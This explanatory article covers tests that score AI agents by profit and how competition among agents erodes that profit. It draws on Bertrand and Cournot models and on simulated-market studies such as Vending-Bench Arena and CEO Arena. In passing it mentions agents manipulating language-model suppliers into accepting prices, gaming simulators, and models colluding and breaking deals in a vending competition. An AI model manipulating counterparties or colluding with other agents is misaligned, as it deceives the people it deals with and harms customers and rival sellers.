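# Competition among AI agents and what money-earning tests measure

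## Tests that score an AI agent by the money it makes

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools to search, run code, send messages and place orders. Most tests of agents set tasks with known answers and measure the share that the agent gets right. In a money-earning test, the tester instead gives the agent some capital and access to a real or simulated market, then scores it by its profit or final balance.

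Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who later became head of Microsoft AI, proposed the best-known test of this kind. In his *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), the AI receives $100,000 and an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform within "a few months". It would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. Growing the money tenfold in six months would require growth of about 47% every month.

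The name refers to a test the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge converses by text and guesses whether the other party is a person or a machine. Language models were close to passing it by 2023, and *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported that two of them had convinced people they were human. Suleyman objected that the test had become easy and also that passing it does not show what a machine can achieve. According to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023), he said that conversation shows nothing about whether a system can plan over long stretches of time. He wanted a test of what an AI can do in the world, and he thought a pass could be "as little as two years away".

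In January 2026, Suleyman restated the test in a post on X as the next milestone on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. He calls the milestone "artificial capable intelligence". Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a ‘test’ for Sam Altman* quotes his wording: "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" Agarwal (2026) covered the post on 6 January in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*. The new version adds the word "legally" but is looser overall, because it drops the retail platform and the deadline. Without a deadline the test is trivial, since an agent could invest the money at 8% a year and have ten times as much in about thirty years. Without the retail platform, an agent could try to pass by trading shares or betting on elections, and those markets work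 quite differently from a shop. According to an unofficial summary of a February 2026 Financial Times interview, published on the site Stellar Moments, Suleyman expected an agent to pass within the year.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) discusses two other economic tests. Under a leaked definition, Microsoft and OpenAI would recognise AGI once OpenAI's technology had generated $100 billion in profits. An agent passes the "Economic Turing Test", favoured by Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, if an employer hires it for a job without knowing that it is an AI. The first test measures what a company earns by selling AI and the second depends on a hiring decision, whereas Suleyman's test makes the agent itself a trader with capital to lose. *Pathways to AGI* also raises the question of whether the AI must create new economic value to reach the $100 billion or only has to bring in the money. The same question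 applies to Suleyman's $1 million, and his wording requires only that the AI bring in the money.

### The case for scoring by money

The many decisions involved in running a business are hard to grade one at a time. A bulk order may look sensible when it is placed, cause heavy losses when a tariff rises, and become profitable again because the seller reprices well. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) mainly argues for profit as a score because it measures the combined outcome of such decisions. In its tests, agents run a simulated cross-border wholesale shop with more than 60 tools, for tasks ranging from market research to customs approvals. Length adds to the difficulty. A slide by Lukas Petersson, co-founder of the testing company Andon Labs, reproduced in AI Engineer (2026), lists a run of the company's vending-machine simulation at about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or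 fewer for the other agent tests on the slide.

Pan and colleagues tested whether the final figure reflects skill or some quirk of the simulator. They held the market fixed and replaced one competent behaviour at a time with one that was careless or tried to game the simulator. Choosing products on evidence of demand left the shop with $63,600 more than the better of two crude alternatives, buying in bulk blindly and buying only the cheapest goods. Prices that covered all costs brought in $50,300 more than the better of near-cost pricing and extreme mark-ups. Careful replies to customers added only $5,600. The score therefore does reflect skill, but how much each skill counts depends on the market. Claude Opus 4.8 turned 84% of customer inquiries into sales, the best rate of the 15 models, but still ran a weak business, while Gemini 3.1 Pro finished first with a rate of 57%.

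It is also hard for an agent to make a profit just by saying the right things. In one run of Business Arena, the model MiniMax M2.5 recognised that freight and tariffs made the same product more expensive to deliver in some countries than in others. But it then wrote a pricing program that charged the same price everywhere, and 98 of its 142 orders sold for less than they cost to deliver. The model might well have got full marks on a test that only asked about delivery costs.

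This advantage holds only if the agent cannot sweet-talk the other side of the deal either. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *E-Commerce Bench*, criticise earlier simulations in which a language model plays the supplier, because an agent may be able to manipulate the model into accepting a price that no real supplier would accept. In their own simulated year of online retail, fixed rules decide every concession and acceptance, and a language model only puts those decisions into words.

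Petersson made the third argument in June 2026 on *Reality*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. He said that a score in dollars has "no ceiling" and so never saturates, whereas a percentage stops at 100. He and his co-founder Axel Backlund added that percentage tests stop being useful well before 100, because many contain faulty questions. Once models reach about 92%, they said, the difference between 92 and 93 is noise.

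Petersson is right about the scale, but a particular market can still limit earnings because it has only so many customers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000 a year from the simulated machine. That is not a strict maximum, but it gives an idea of how much the market offers. In Business Arena, the best strategy written by human experts reached $436,195 from a start of $80,000, while the best model averaged $188,488. The models still had plenty of room to earn more, so Petersson's point holds in practice for now. But that room depends on the market, and a tester could increase it by adding customers, without changing the agents.

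### Earnings depend on the market as well as the agent

An agent's earnings can be written as E(agent, market). E is profit, meaning revenue minus all costs, and "market" covers everything outside the agent that affects the result: customers, rivals, prices, and the cost of supplies and computing. Luck also affects the result, so E is best treated as an average over many runs. In E-Commerce Bench, for example, GPT-5.5 started with ¥100,000 and finished with ¥702,000 on average, but two of its five runs ended in bankruptcy. A single trial with real money could have ended in either a large profit or bankruptcy.

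"All costs" includes the cost of running the AI, which Fan and colleagues note that their score ignores. Their top earner, GPT-5.6 Sol, made about 3,700 tool calls a year. The runner-up, Fable 5, made about 1,500 and earned more per call. If every call cost the same, Fable 5 would overtake Sol only at a price above about ¥285 per call, so the omission does not change which model ranks first. For a business with small profit margins, the same omission could make a loss look like a profit.

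Suppose agent A sells 1,000 desk lamps a year. Each lamp costs it $18, and running the agent costs $2,000 a year. Lamps sell for $30 in the first year, but by the second, competition from other sellers has pushed the price down to $21.

E(A, first-year market) = 1,000 × ($30 − $18) − $2,000 = $10,000

E(A, second-year market) = 1,000 × ($21 − $18) − $2,000 = $1,000

Agent A has not changed. It does the same work equally well, and its score has fallen by nine tenths.

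The margin is the profit on one sale before overheads such as the AI bill. In this example, it fell from $12 a lamp to $3. Entry is the arrival of new competitors, like the other sellers here, in a market where there is money to be made. Suppose a better agent, B, joins in the second year and finds a supplier who charges $17. That saving is B's edge, its advantage over its rivals at the time. If B also sells 1,000 lamps and has the same AI bill, it earns $2,000. B earns more than A in the same market, but a reader who saw only A's $10,000 from the first year and B's $2,000 from the second would conclude that agents had got worse. B could also lose its edge without getting any worse, if A found the same supplier.

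An agent can make money without a product of its own through arbitrage, which is buying and selling equivalent things at different prices for a near-certain gain. For example, if one website sells a lamp for $20 and a buyer on another has a standing offer of $26, the agent can buy the lamp, sell it to that buyer, and keep the difference after postage. This is an extreme case of dependence on the market, because the gain exists only until somebody else closes the price gap. An agent that arrives a second too late earns nothing, even if it knows the product well.

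The rankings of real models also change from one market to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first of 15 in Business Arena but 14th of 18 in E-Commerce Bench, where it ended the year with ¥130,000 on average and went bankrupt in two of five runs. The two teams also gave the model different tools and settings, which may explain some of the gap. Still, neither rank is enough to judge how well Gemini 3.1 Pro runs a shop in general.

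For the same reason, GPT-5.6 Sol's result in E-Commerce Bench resembles a pass of Suleyman's test but falls short of one. The model turned ¥100,000 into ¥1,431,425 on average in a simulated year. But fixed rules governed how customers and suppliers responded, and each model ran alone, so no other agent could watch its best-selling goods and undercut them the following week, as the lamp sellers did to A.

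Suleyman's test can be defended against this objection. He said that he cared less about whether a machine is intelligent as such than about whether it can make "a meaningful impact in the world", and that impact naturally depends on conditions in the world. The test holds up fairly well as a milestone to pass once. If an agent makes the million in a real market, and does so often enough to rule out luck, then agents of that kind could do it in that market at that time. Failure is much harder to interpret, because an agent might fall short in 2029 either because it is weak or because a thousand equally strong agents were selling the same products. For a similar reason, a pass is shaky evidence about the wider economy. Suleyman expects it to show that AI can take over vast portions of business activity, and it may, but the thousandth agent to try could earn far less than the first one to multiply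 its money tenfold.

Running the test for real does not remove the problem. Pan and colleagues chose a simulation partly because a failing agent would waste real capital and mislead real customers, and partly because nobody can hold a live market constant between runs. Some companies are going ahead with real money anyway. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) describes a plan by the start-up Skyfall AI to buy a small software or e-commerce business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it. Such a trial can show whether the AI copes with real customers and bills. But if Skyfall repeated it two years later with a better model and earned less, nobody could tell why from the accounts alone.

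How much this matters depends on three separate things. The first is whether capable rivals erode each other's profits at all, since sellers sometimes manage to keep prices up. The second is how quickly they do it, since an agent can build a business on an advantage that lasts twenty years but not on one that lasts a fifth of a second. The third is whether results from different years can still be compared. Slow erosion would leave scores from neighbouring years roughly comparable. Fast erosion would make scores harder to compare in a live-market test, where customers, prices and rivals change between runs, but not in a fixed-market test, where they stay the same.

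## What economic theory predicts when capable rivals multiply

Economists modeled how rivals erode each other's profits long before AI agents existed. Their models carry over to agents quite easily because a seller in such a model consists only of its costs and a rule for choosing a price or a quantity. The result is the same whether a person or a program applies the rule.

### Sellers of the same product

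The harshest of these models goes back to the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who sketched it in 1883. Two sellers offer the same product, either can supply every customer, and customers buy from whoever is cheaper. Suppose a desk lamp costs each seller $18 and one of them charges $30. The other can take all the customers by charging $29.99, which gives the first a reason to charge $29.98, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches $18. It stops there because a seller who charged more would lose every customer, and one who charged less would lose money on every lamp.

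Two sellers are enough for this result. A third or a thousandth changes nothing, since the margin has already gone.

A seller with lower costs than its rival can still make a profit. If one of the two finds a supplier who charges $17, it can charge $17.99, take the whole market and make 99 cents a lamp until the other finds the same supplier. Profit in Bertrand's market therefore depends on the gap between the best seller and the next best. Two agents that run their shops equally well make no profit, whether their skill is high or low.

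Competition is less severe than this in most real markets. Sellers run out of stock, customers have favourite shops and designs, and rivals who watch each other's prices every day sometimes keep them high (collusion). Limited stock alone can prevent the price from settling, because once the cheapest seller has sold out, the next one can charge more, and the undercutting starts over.

Antoine Augustin Cournot, another French mathematician, had published a milder model in 1838. His sellers choose how much to bring to market, and the price moves until everything sells. This suits a merchant who has to order stock from a factory months ahead, as an agent taking Suleyman's test might. Suppose the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units on sale each day, and every unit costs $20. A seller that brings q units while its rivals bring R between them earns (80 − R − q) × q a day, which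 is highest when q = (80 − R)/2. If N identical sellers all choose in this way, each sells 80/(N + 1) units with a margin of 80/(N + 1) dollars, so

profit per seller = 6,400 / (N + 1)²

| Sellers | Price | Units sold by each | Daily profit of each | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 4 | $36 | 16 | $256 | $1,024 |
| 9 | $28 | 8 | $64 | $576 |

The formula contains a square because new rivals reduce both the number of units each seller sells and the profit it makes on each unit. If nine sellers split the single seller's $1,600 equally, each would get $178. Each gets $64 instead because competition also lowers the price.

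If one seller in the four-seller market, perhaps run by a better agent, cuts its unit cost to $10 while the others stay at $20, the price falls from $36 to $34. The improved seller makes $24 on each of 24 units, so its daily profit rises from $256 to $576. That profit falls to $484 when one rival also reaches a cost of $10, to $400 when a second does and to $324 when the third does. The first seller's score has then fallen by 44%, although its capability, meaning what it can do in given circumstances, hasn't changed.

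In Bertrand's version of the same market, the improved seller would make almost $800 a day while it alone had the lower cost, and nothing once a single rival matched that cost.

An agent that doesn't improve earns less when its rivals do. If its cost stays at $20 while the other three agents' costs fall to $10, its daily profit in Cournot's market falls from $256 to $100. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, build a theory of the AI industry on the same mechanism. In their model, customers pay for how good an AI system is relative to the alternatives, so one firm's advance reduces the value of what its rivals already own. They call this the Red Queen Effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

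So far the number of sellers has been fixed, but profits attract more of them. Suppose that keeping a shop open costs $100 a day on top of the cost of the goods. Seven sellers would each make 6,400/64 = $100, which just covers the cost of the shop, so an eighth would stay away. If AI cuts that overhead to $4 a day, the market has room for 39 sellers. In both cases, the sellers have nothing left after all costs. Cheap and capable AI thus lowers a seller's own costs, but it also lowers the cost of becoming its rival.

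### Traders who look for pricing errors

Under Suleyman's 2026 wording, an agent could also try to make its million by trading. Traders' own orders erode their profits. If an agent discovers that a share selling at $10 is worth $12, its buying pushes the price up, as does buying by everyone else who discovers the same thing. Once the price reaches $12, traders can no longer profit by acting on the discovery, even though it is still correct.

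Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), a writer on AI risk and rationality, gave this process a name in *Markets are Anti-Inductive*. He imagines a coin of unknown bias that has come up heads nine times in a row. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of another head at ten in eleven. He writes that this is a good answer in science, but in finance, if everyone else has seen the nine heads too, the odds are probably back to even. Induction means expecting an observed pattern to continue. Traders who notice a pattern in prices exploit it until it disappears, so those who expect it to continue lose money.

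The coin is misleading if taken literally, and Yudkowsky added a postscript calling it a humorous exaggeration. A commenter on the post, behemoth, offered a more exact version, in which the coin keeps its bias whatever anyone believes, but a contract that pays $1 for heads will cost about 91 cents. Heads is still easy to predict, but betting on it no longer makes money. An agent could therefore forecast very well and earn nothing on a money-earning test. A test that scored the forecasts themselves would measure that skill.

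Some patterns survive even though everyone knows about them. Another commenter observed that two shares in the same company always move together, and will continue to do so because nobody can profit from knowing it. The argument therefore covers only patterns that a trader could exploit.

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that prices can't be perfectly accurate if research costs something. If trading immediately made prices reflect everything traders knew, no one could recover the cost of research, so no one would do any. But then prices would reflect nothing, and the first trader to do research would make money.

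Their model has a safe asset and a risky one. A trader can pay a cost c to learn part of the risky asset's return in advance, but the rest is unpredictable. Traders who do not pay see only the price and try to infer from it what the others know. They cannot do so exactly, because the price also moves with random changes in the asset's supply, which Grossman and Stiglitz call noise.

The benefit of research shrinks as more traders pay for it. The price gives away more of what they have learned, and each informed trader has fewer uninformed ones to profit from. Traders switch from one group to the other until both are equally well off after the cost of research. At that point

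variance given the price alone / variance after research = e^(2ac)

where variance measures how uncertain the return still is and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If a × c is 0.05, a trader who relies on the price faces about 10.5% more variance than one who has done the research. If the cost of research halves, the gap shrinks to about 5.1%. AI presumably does make research cheaper, and in this model that leaves everyone with smaller errors to find.

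The gains from trading on errors still cover the cost of finding them. But a test that subtracts all costs would show little or no profit for a typical trader. Grossman and Stiglitz assume that everyone pays the same for research. An agent that could do research more cheaply than its rivals would keep the difference, at least until their costs fell to the same level.

In the model, when careless traders add noise to a market, they attract just enough additional informed traders to leave prices as informative as before. The model also predicts that if research becomes so cheap that everybody does it, traders will hold nearly the same beliefs and have little reason to trade with one another, so the market will become very thin.

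These results rest partly on the convenient assumption that a trader's wealth does not affect how much risk they take. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) instead assumes that wealthier traders take larger positions, and finds that private information keeps some value even without noise. So research can still earn some reward without a supply of careless traders. How AI changes the size of that reward is less settled. *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (2025) hypothesizes that cheap machine-learning models will force traders to meet higher standards of efficiency. This fits Grossman and Stiglitz's result about cheaper research, but it is a hypothesis, not a measurement.

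Skill can also fail to show up in returns when it attracts more money to manage. Investment funds that beat the market in one year show little sign of doing so again, and many economists had concluded that their success was luck. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, showed that the same record would appear if managers differed greatly in skill and investors behaved sensibly. Investors move their money to managers who have done well. A larger fund is harder to run profitably, because its orders move prices against it and it has to spread more money across its good ideas. Investors keep adding money until they can expect to earn no more, after fees, than they would from tracking the market.

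Suppose that funds charge a fee of 1.5% and that every $100 million under management lowers a fund's return by one percentage point. A manager who could beat the market by 6.5 points with a tiny fund would attract $500 million, leaving investors with an advantage of 6.5 − 5 − 1.5 = 0. A manager who could beat it by 3.5 points would attract $200 million, and 3.5 − 2 − 1.5 is also zero. Investors do equally well with either manager, but the more skilled one runs a larger fund and collects $7.5 million a year in fees, compared with $3 million for the other.

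Berk and Green fitted their full model to data on how long funds survive and how investors move money, and inferred that about 80% of managers could earn returns above their fees on at least the first dollar they managed. This estimate depends on the model being right. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green mishandle the step where investment gains or losses push a fund away from its best size. In Farnsworth's alternative, investors still learn from results whether a manager is skilled.

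Copies of an AI agent could lower its returns, as new money lowers a fund's. One agent trading $100,000 is too small to move most prices. If it does well and a thousand people each run a copy with the same sum, they will be trading $100 million on the same opportunities. In Berk and Green's model, the fund manager keeps the gains because nobody else can supply the same skill. If anyone can rent the same AI, its user doesn't have that advantage, and much of the gain may go instead to the company that rents it out.

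### Where lasting profit could come from

In practice, however, arbitrage usually requires capital and carries risk, whereas textbook arbitrage involves neither. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) explain why in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, using the example of two identical contracts for German government bonds, one priced at DM240,000 in London and the other at DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the first, sells the second and deposits DM6,500 with the two exchanges as security. If the prices meet, the trader gains DM5,000. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, the exchange there immediately demands another DM5,000. Although the trade now looks twice as attractive, a trader who has run out of cash must abandon it at a loss.

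Most professional arbitrageurs also depend on other people's money. Their investors see the losses without understanding the trade, and some withdraw. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a 10% trading loss can lead investors to withdraw enough that the money a trader controls falls by 20%. Traders then have to sell when the pricing error is largest, and their selling increases it. Pricing errors can therefore persist after capable traders have found them. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Many funds bought them as bargains, lost most of their money as prices kept falling, and had to sell before the recovery.

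An AI agent trading its own $100,000 has no investors who could panic, but it can run out of cash in the same way as the bond trader. It may also run out of time. Shleifer and Vishny report that buying shares that were cheap relative to a company's assets had beaten the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in only about 60% of one-year periods, but much more reliably over five years. Many agents following a sound strategy of this kind would fail a test that lasted only a few months.

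They expected new and hard-to-understand opportunities to last longest. They thought even well-known ones would fade slowly, because investors take a long time to act on published research. AI agents that read everything as it appears could shorten that delay considerably, but they would do less about the shortage of patient capital.

Outside trading, the best protection against rivals is to own something they cannot copy or obtain. Economists call the lasting profit it produces a rent. A licence is the simplest example. If the law allowed only four sellers in Cournot's market, the price would stay at $36 and each seller would keep making $256 a day, no matter how many capable agents wanted to join.

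Data can have a similar effect. Zhang and Zhang's model includes firms that improve their AI by learning from users, so a better product attracts more users, who provide more data. If a firm gathers data faster than its old data goes out of date, it can take nearly the whole market, even when the firms started out equal. Customers' trust can also concentrate business. In the simulated freelance markets of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a few agents with high reputations could dominate unless the tasks were varied or each agent could take on only a limited amount of work. An equally capable newcomer with no track record would struggle to displace them.

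Computing power is a less certain source of rent for an agent. When chips are scarce, an agent with more of them can examine more products or prices than its rivals. But if it hires them at the market rate, scarcity raises the rate it pays, and the owner of the chips collects the rent.

Rents make profits last without making them a better measure of capability. A mediocre agent with a licence can easily outscore an excellent agent that lacks one. This matters even for Suleyman's original test, in which a person would still open the bank account and sign the contracts. If that person also let the agent use a shop account with thousands of good reviews, some of the profit would come from the reviews. If the agent started with only the $100,000, its profit would understate its capability, because others would hold the rents in its market.

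The most promising source of lasting profit for such an agent is a new product, which Suleyman's original test required. In Cournot's model, the inventor of a product starts out alone and earns $1,600 a day, while four sellers of the same product would earn $256 each. A patent can keep rivals out for years. Even after imitators arrive, some customers may prefer the original, so the inventor can charge a little more than they do without losing every customer. Competition is therefore less likely to erode profits in a test that requires an original product than in one that lets the agent resell other people's goods. Requiring an original product also tests the agent's ability to find a market where it has no rivals yet, which Bertrand's and Cournot's models leave out.

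*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the economist William Nordhaus, estimates that innovators in American business between 1948 and 2001 captured only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created for society, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers. He estimated that the innovators' initial share was around 7% and that their extra profits then shrank by around 20% a year, so about half would be gone after three years.

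At the average rate of 2.2%, an agent would have to create about $41 million of value to keep $900,000, the gain Suleyman asks for. That is a lot for a new kitchen gadget. But the estimate is an average for a whole economy over half a century, and individual innovators can do far better or far worse. It also excludes from profit the ordinary return that a business earns on its capital. The estimate shows that lasting profits from innovation are typically small compared with its benefits, though a few innovators can still become very rich.

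Growth can offset the arrival of rivals too. In Cournot's market, going from four sellers to nine cuts each one's profit to a quarter, so each would earn as much as before if the number of customers quadrupled. Cheap AI might well expand some markets that much by making services affordable to people who could never pay for them. But a larger market also attracts more sellers. With the overhead of $100 a day used earlier, a market four times the size has room for 15 sellers instead of seven, and profit after overhead is back to zero once they have all arrived.

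Profits from growth therefore depend on entering a market first. A capable agent could still earn a steady income from temporary advantages by leaving each market as margins shrink and entering the next before its rivals do. If those rivals also learned to spot new markets, its income would depend on staying faster than them.

### How fast and how far profits fall

Economic theory predicts that in ordinary competition, if rivals become equally capable and nothing keeps them out, profits fall towards the point where revenue just covers costs. It is much less helpful for predicting how long this takes. Bertrand's and Cournot's models compare one equilibrium with another and don't include time. The lamp price falls from $30 to $18 through hundreds of small cuts, and the calculation is the same whether each cut takes a second on a website or a season in a printed catalogue. Grossman and Stiglitz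 likewise describe the market after traders have finished switching between doing research and not doing it.

The size of the fall is uncertain as well. With four equal sellers, each earns $256 a day in the Cournot model and nothing in the Bertrand model. Online shops can change their prices within minutes, which is closer to Bertrand, but many also have to commit to stock in advance, which is closer to Cournot. Deciding which model better describes shops run by AI agents requires observing how those shops behave. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) notes that economists have well-established theories of entry and market dominance, but hardly anyone has applied them to marketplaces of AI agents. It proposes studying these questions in simulations in which agents compete for customers and researchers record how market shares change.

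## Simulated markets in which AI agents compete

In a simulation, the same agent can run the same business twice, once alone and once among rivals, which nobody can arrange in a live market. The difference in profit shows how much the rivals cost it.

### One vending machine or four

In Vending-Bench, a simulation Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an AI agent runs a vending-machine business for one simulated year. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders snacks and drinks, sets prices and collects the revenue. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. According to Epoch AI, a later version, Vending-Bench 2, adds hostile suppliers and delays, and averages each model's score over five runs.

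In the Vending-Bench Arena, several agents, usually four, each run a vending machine at the same location and sell to the same customers. They can see one another's prices and stock, exchange emails, and transfer money or products. Each agent's score depends only on its own profit.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) compares the profits of 12 models in the Arena with what the same models made alone. On average, they made $3,076 alone and $1,447 in the Arena. Nine models earned less among rivals and three earned slightly more. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which weighs the number and size of the falls against those of the rises, gave p = 0.021. If rivals made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur only about 2% of the time. The models made about 5.7 tool calls per simulated day in both settings,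 so reduced activity does not explain the lower profits.

The 53% fall could come entirely from dividing the customers. An equal four-way split of $3,076 would give each agent $769, and the Arena agents averaged nearly twice that. If both versions have the same number of customers, price-cutting need not have played any part. If the Arena had four times as many, each agent would have as many customers as before, and something else, such as lower prices, would have to explain the whole fall. Li and colleagues do not separate these causes.

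Four agents earning $1,447 each would make about $5,800 together, 88% more than one agent alone. In Cournot's model, four identical sellers together make only 64% of what a single seller would. A larger pool of customers would explain the difference, but so would poor management. Cournot's single seller earns as much as the market allows, but an AI agent running a vending machine may earn far less. The estimate of $63,000 for a strong human strategy in Vending-Bench 2 suggests that solo agents could have earned much more. Four sellers who each miss most of their opportunities can share a location without taking many sales from one another. If so, competition should reduce earnings more as agents get better. Agents in the Arena can also pool their orders to reach a supplier's minimum, which a solo agent cannot do.

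The largest falls were among flagship models, the most capable ones their developers sell. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 fell behind their solo results early in the year, and the gap kept widening. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well as they had alone or slightly better. Li and colleagues conclude that the most capable models lose the most from competition. That is correct in dollars, but a model that makes almost nothing alone has almost nothing to lose, so the flagships would have the largest falls even if every model lost the same 53%.

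Arena scores are also harder to compare with one another than solo scores, because the models did not all face the same rivals. The 20 Arena runs produced 79 results for 13 models, about six per model, and the line-up changed between groups of runs. A model that faces three weak rivals has an easier year than one that faces three flagship models.

The same difficulty affects scores reported in the news. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5 an average balance of $11,182, apparently from a year in which it competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. That is more than seven times the Arena average in Li and colleagues' comparison. But the rivals had changed as well as the model, so the two figures cannot show how much of the increase came from Opus 5 being better at running its business. If the $11,182 comes from solo runs instead,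 it should be compared with $3,076, and the increase is less than fourfold.

### Replacing one agent with a fixed rule

Comparing an agent's solo and Arena profits shows how much rivals reduce its profit, but not how it affects theirs. An agent can earn more by selling to people who would otherwise have bought nothing or by taking customers from other sellers, and its own accounts could look the same in both cases.

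In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a larger market to tell these cases apart. Eight firms sell the same three products for 500 simulated days. Each starts with $500,000 in cash and a small stock of goods. Every seven days, the model running each firm can change its prices, stock levels, advertising, product development, customer support and capacity. The firms compete for about 690 potential purchases a day, and customers who like none of the offers can choose not to buy. A firm's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus the value of its starting cash and stock.

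This score leaves out the cost of running the AI, but this hardly matters here. Each AI-run firm used about 22 million tokens per run (tokens are the fragments of text that developers charge for). Even at $10 per million tokens, that would cost only $220.

Yan and colleagues ran the market with a different model in charge of each of the eight firms, then ran it eight more times, each time replacing one of the models with a fixed rule. The other seven models kept their places and could react to the replacement. Yan and colleagues call this method matched replacement. The rule charges the standard prices, restocks to set levels, spends $175 a day on development, advertising, reliability and support, and never reacts to rivals. It serves as a reference agent, meaning an agent that testers run unchanged under the same conditions as a new one, for comparison. They repeated all nine line-ups under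 three random seeds, which are numbers that fix a simulator's chance events, such as swings in demand. This produced 27 markets and 216 results for individual firms.

For each model, three quantities follow:

own gain = the model's score − the rule's score in the same place

effect on rivals = the seven rivals' combined score with the model present − their combined score with the rule present

change in the whole market = own gain + effect on rivals

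GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, made about $132,000 more than the rule did in its place, while its seven rivals together made $221,000 less, a loss of $1.68 for every dollar Sol gained. Combined earnings in the market were therefore about $90,000 lower.

The table gives averages over the three seeds, in thousands of dollars. The average score covers every market a model took part in. Some rows are off by one because of rounding.

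| Model | Average score | Own gain over the rule | Effect on rivals | Change in the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 117 | +116 | +350 | +467 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 | +132 | −221 | −90 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8 | +23 | +134 | +157 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | +14 | −98 | −84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | −53 | +109 | +56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | −55 | −518 | −573 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | −327 | −131 | −458 |
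| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | −460 | −180 | −640 |

A test that reported only each model's own profit would make Astra and Sol look similarly capable, since each beat the rule by over $100,000. But they had opposite effects on the rest of the market. Sol advertised heavily and won between 13,000 and 16,400 more consumer orders than the rule, depending on the seed, while Astra won between 6,200 and 7,200 more. Sol also had higher average revenue, $1.84 million compared with Astra's $1.46 million, but Astra kept more of its revenue because it spent less on advertising and cancelled capacity it didn't need.

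Astra's rivals did better because their spending fell by more than their revenue. On average, their combined revenue was $437,000 lower than when they competed against the rule, but their spending was $793,000 lower. When they competed against Sol, their revenue was $1,066,000 lower and their spending only $882,000 lower. Much of the benefit to Astra's rivals may therefore have come from Astra discouraging them from wasting money. Yan and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, since every firm was reacting to every other and the causes cannot be determined from the accounts alone.

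DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than the rule and still cost its rivals $518,000, more than any other model did. Economic models of competition usually assume competent sellers, but a seller that sets prices too low takes customers from all the others while losing money itself. Other agents may also copy its prices. Doubao Seed 1.8's notes on its decisions show it deliberately following DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one market it cut its premium product from $130 to $125 to match. In another it matched a price of $130 and then cut a further $10, to $120. The product costs the firm $85, so its margin falls from $50 at the standard price of $135 to $35 at $120. This is Bertrand's undercutting on a small scale, except that one of the two sellers was already running at a loss.

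### How far the results depend on the comparison

Astra's effect on its rivals was positive under all three seeds, at $366,000, $519,000 and $167,000. Yan and colleagues then repeated the first comparison twice with the same seed. The models' choices vary from run to run even when the chance events are the same, and the repeats gave effects of −$168,000 and +$313,000. Sol's effect was steadier with that seed, at −$333,000, −$347,000 and −$320,000, but under another seed its rivals did $197,000 better. Each model therefore had at least one result with the opposite sign from its average.

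The choice of reference agent also matters. For the first seed, Yan and colleagues also replaced each model with a firm that left its opening settings unchanged. Astra's gain rose from $129,000 to $230,000, because the passive firm was easier to beat than the rule. Its effect on rivals changed from a gain of $170,000 to a loss of $152,000. Sol's rivals lost more than $330,000 in both comparisons. The claim that Astra was good for its rivals therefore makes sense only if it specifies who would otherwise have run the firm.

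The rule's own results are the best evidence in CEO Arena that an agent's profit depends on its competitors. Yan and colleagues chose the rule from 24 candidates by testing each one in a separate market against eight other rule-based firms. In that market, it made an average profit of $79,496 under three new seeds. In the markets with AI-run firms, the same rule lost an average of $47,300, a drop of about $127,000.

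The other differences between the two settings do not explain the fall very well. The market in which the rule made a profit had nine firms rather than eight, with the same total demand, so each firm had fewer potential customers. The seeds also differed, but the rule made between $49,793 and $104,331 under each of the six seeds in the first setting. A more serious reservation is that Yan and colleagues chose the rule because it did well against the rivals in that setting, and a rule chosen for its results against AI-run firms might have lost less. Even so, an agent that looked profitable in one market lost money in another without getting any worse, just as the lamp seller's profit fell when rivals arrived.

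Only three models, Astra, Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max, made a profit on average. Of the 216 results, 145 were losses, and 16 firms went bankrupt. Some of these losses and bankruptcies were due to bad management, and more customers would not have prevented them. In one market, Doubao raised its inventory targets so far that it spent $469,372 on goods in one day, nearly all its cash. In another, DeepSeek V4 Pro set daily budgets of $75,000 for development and $63,450 for advertising, and went bankrupt on the third day.

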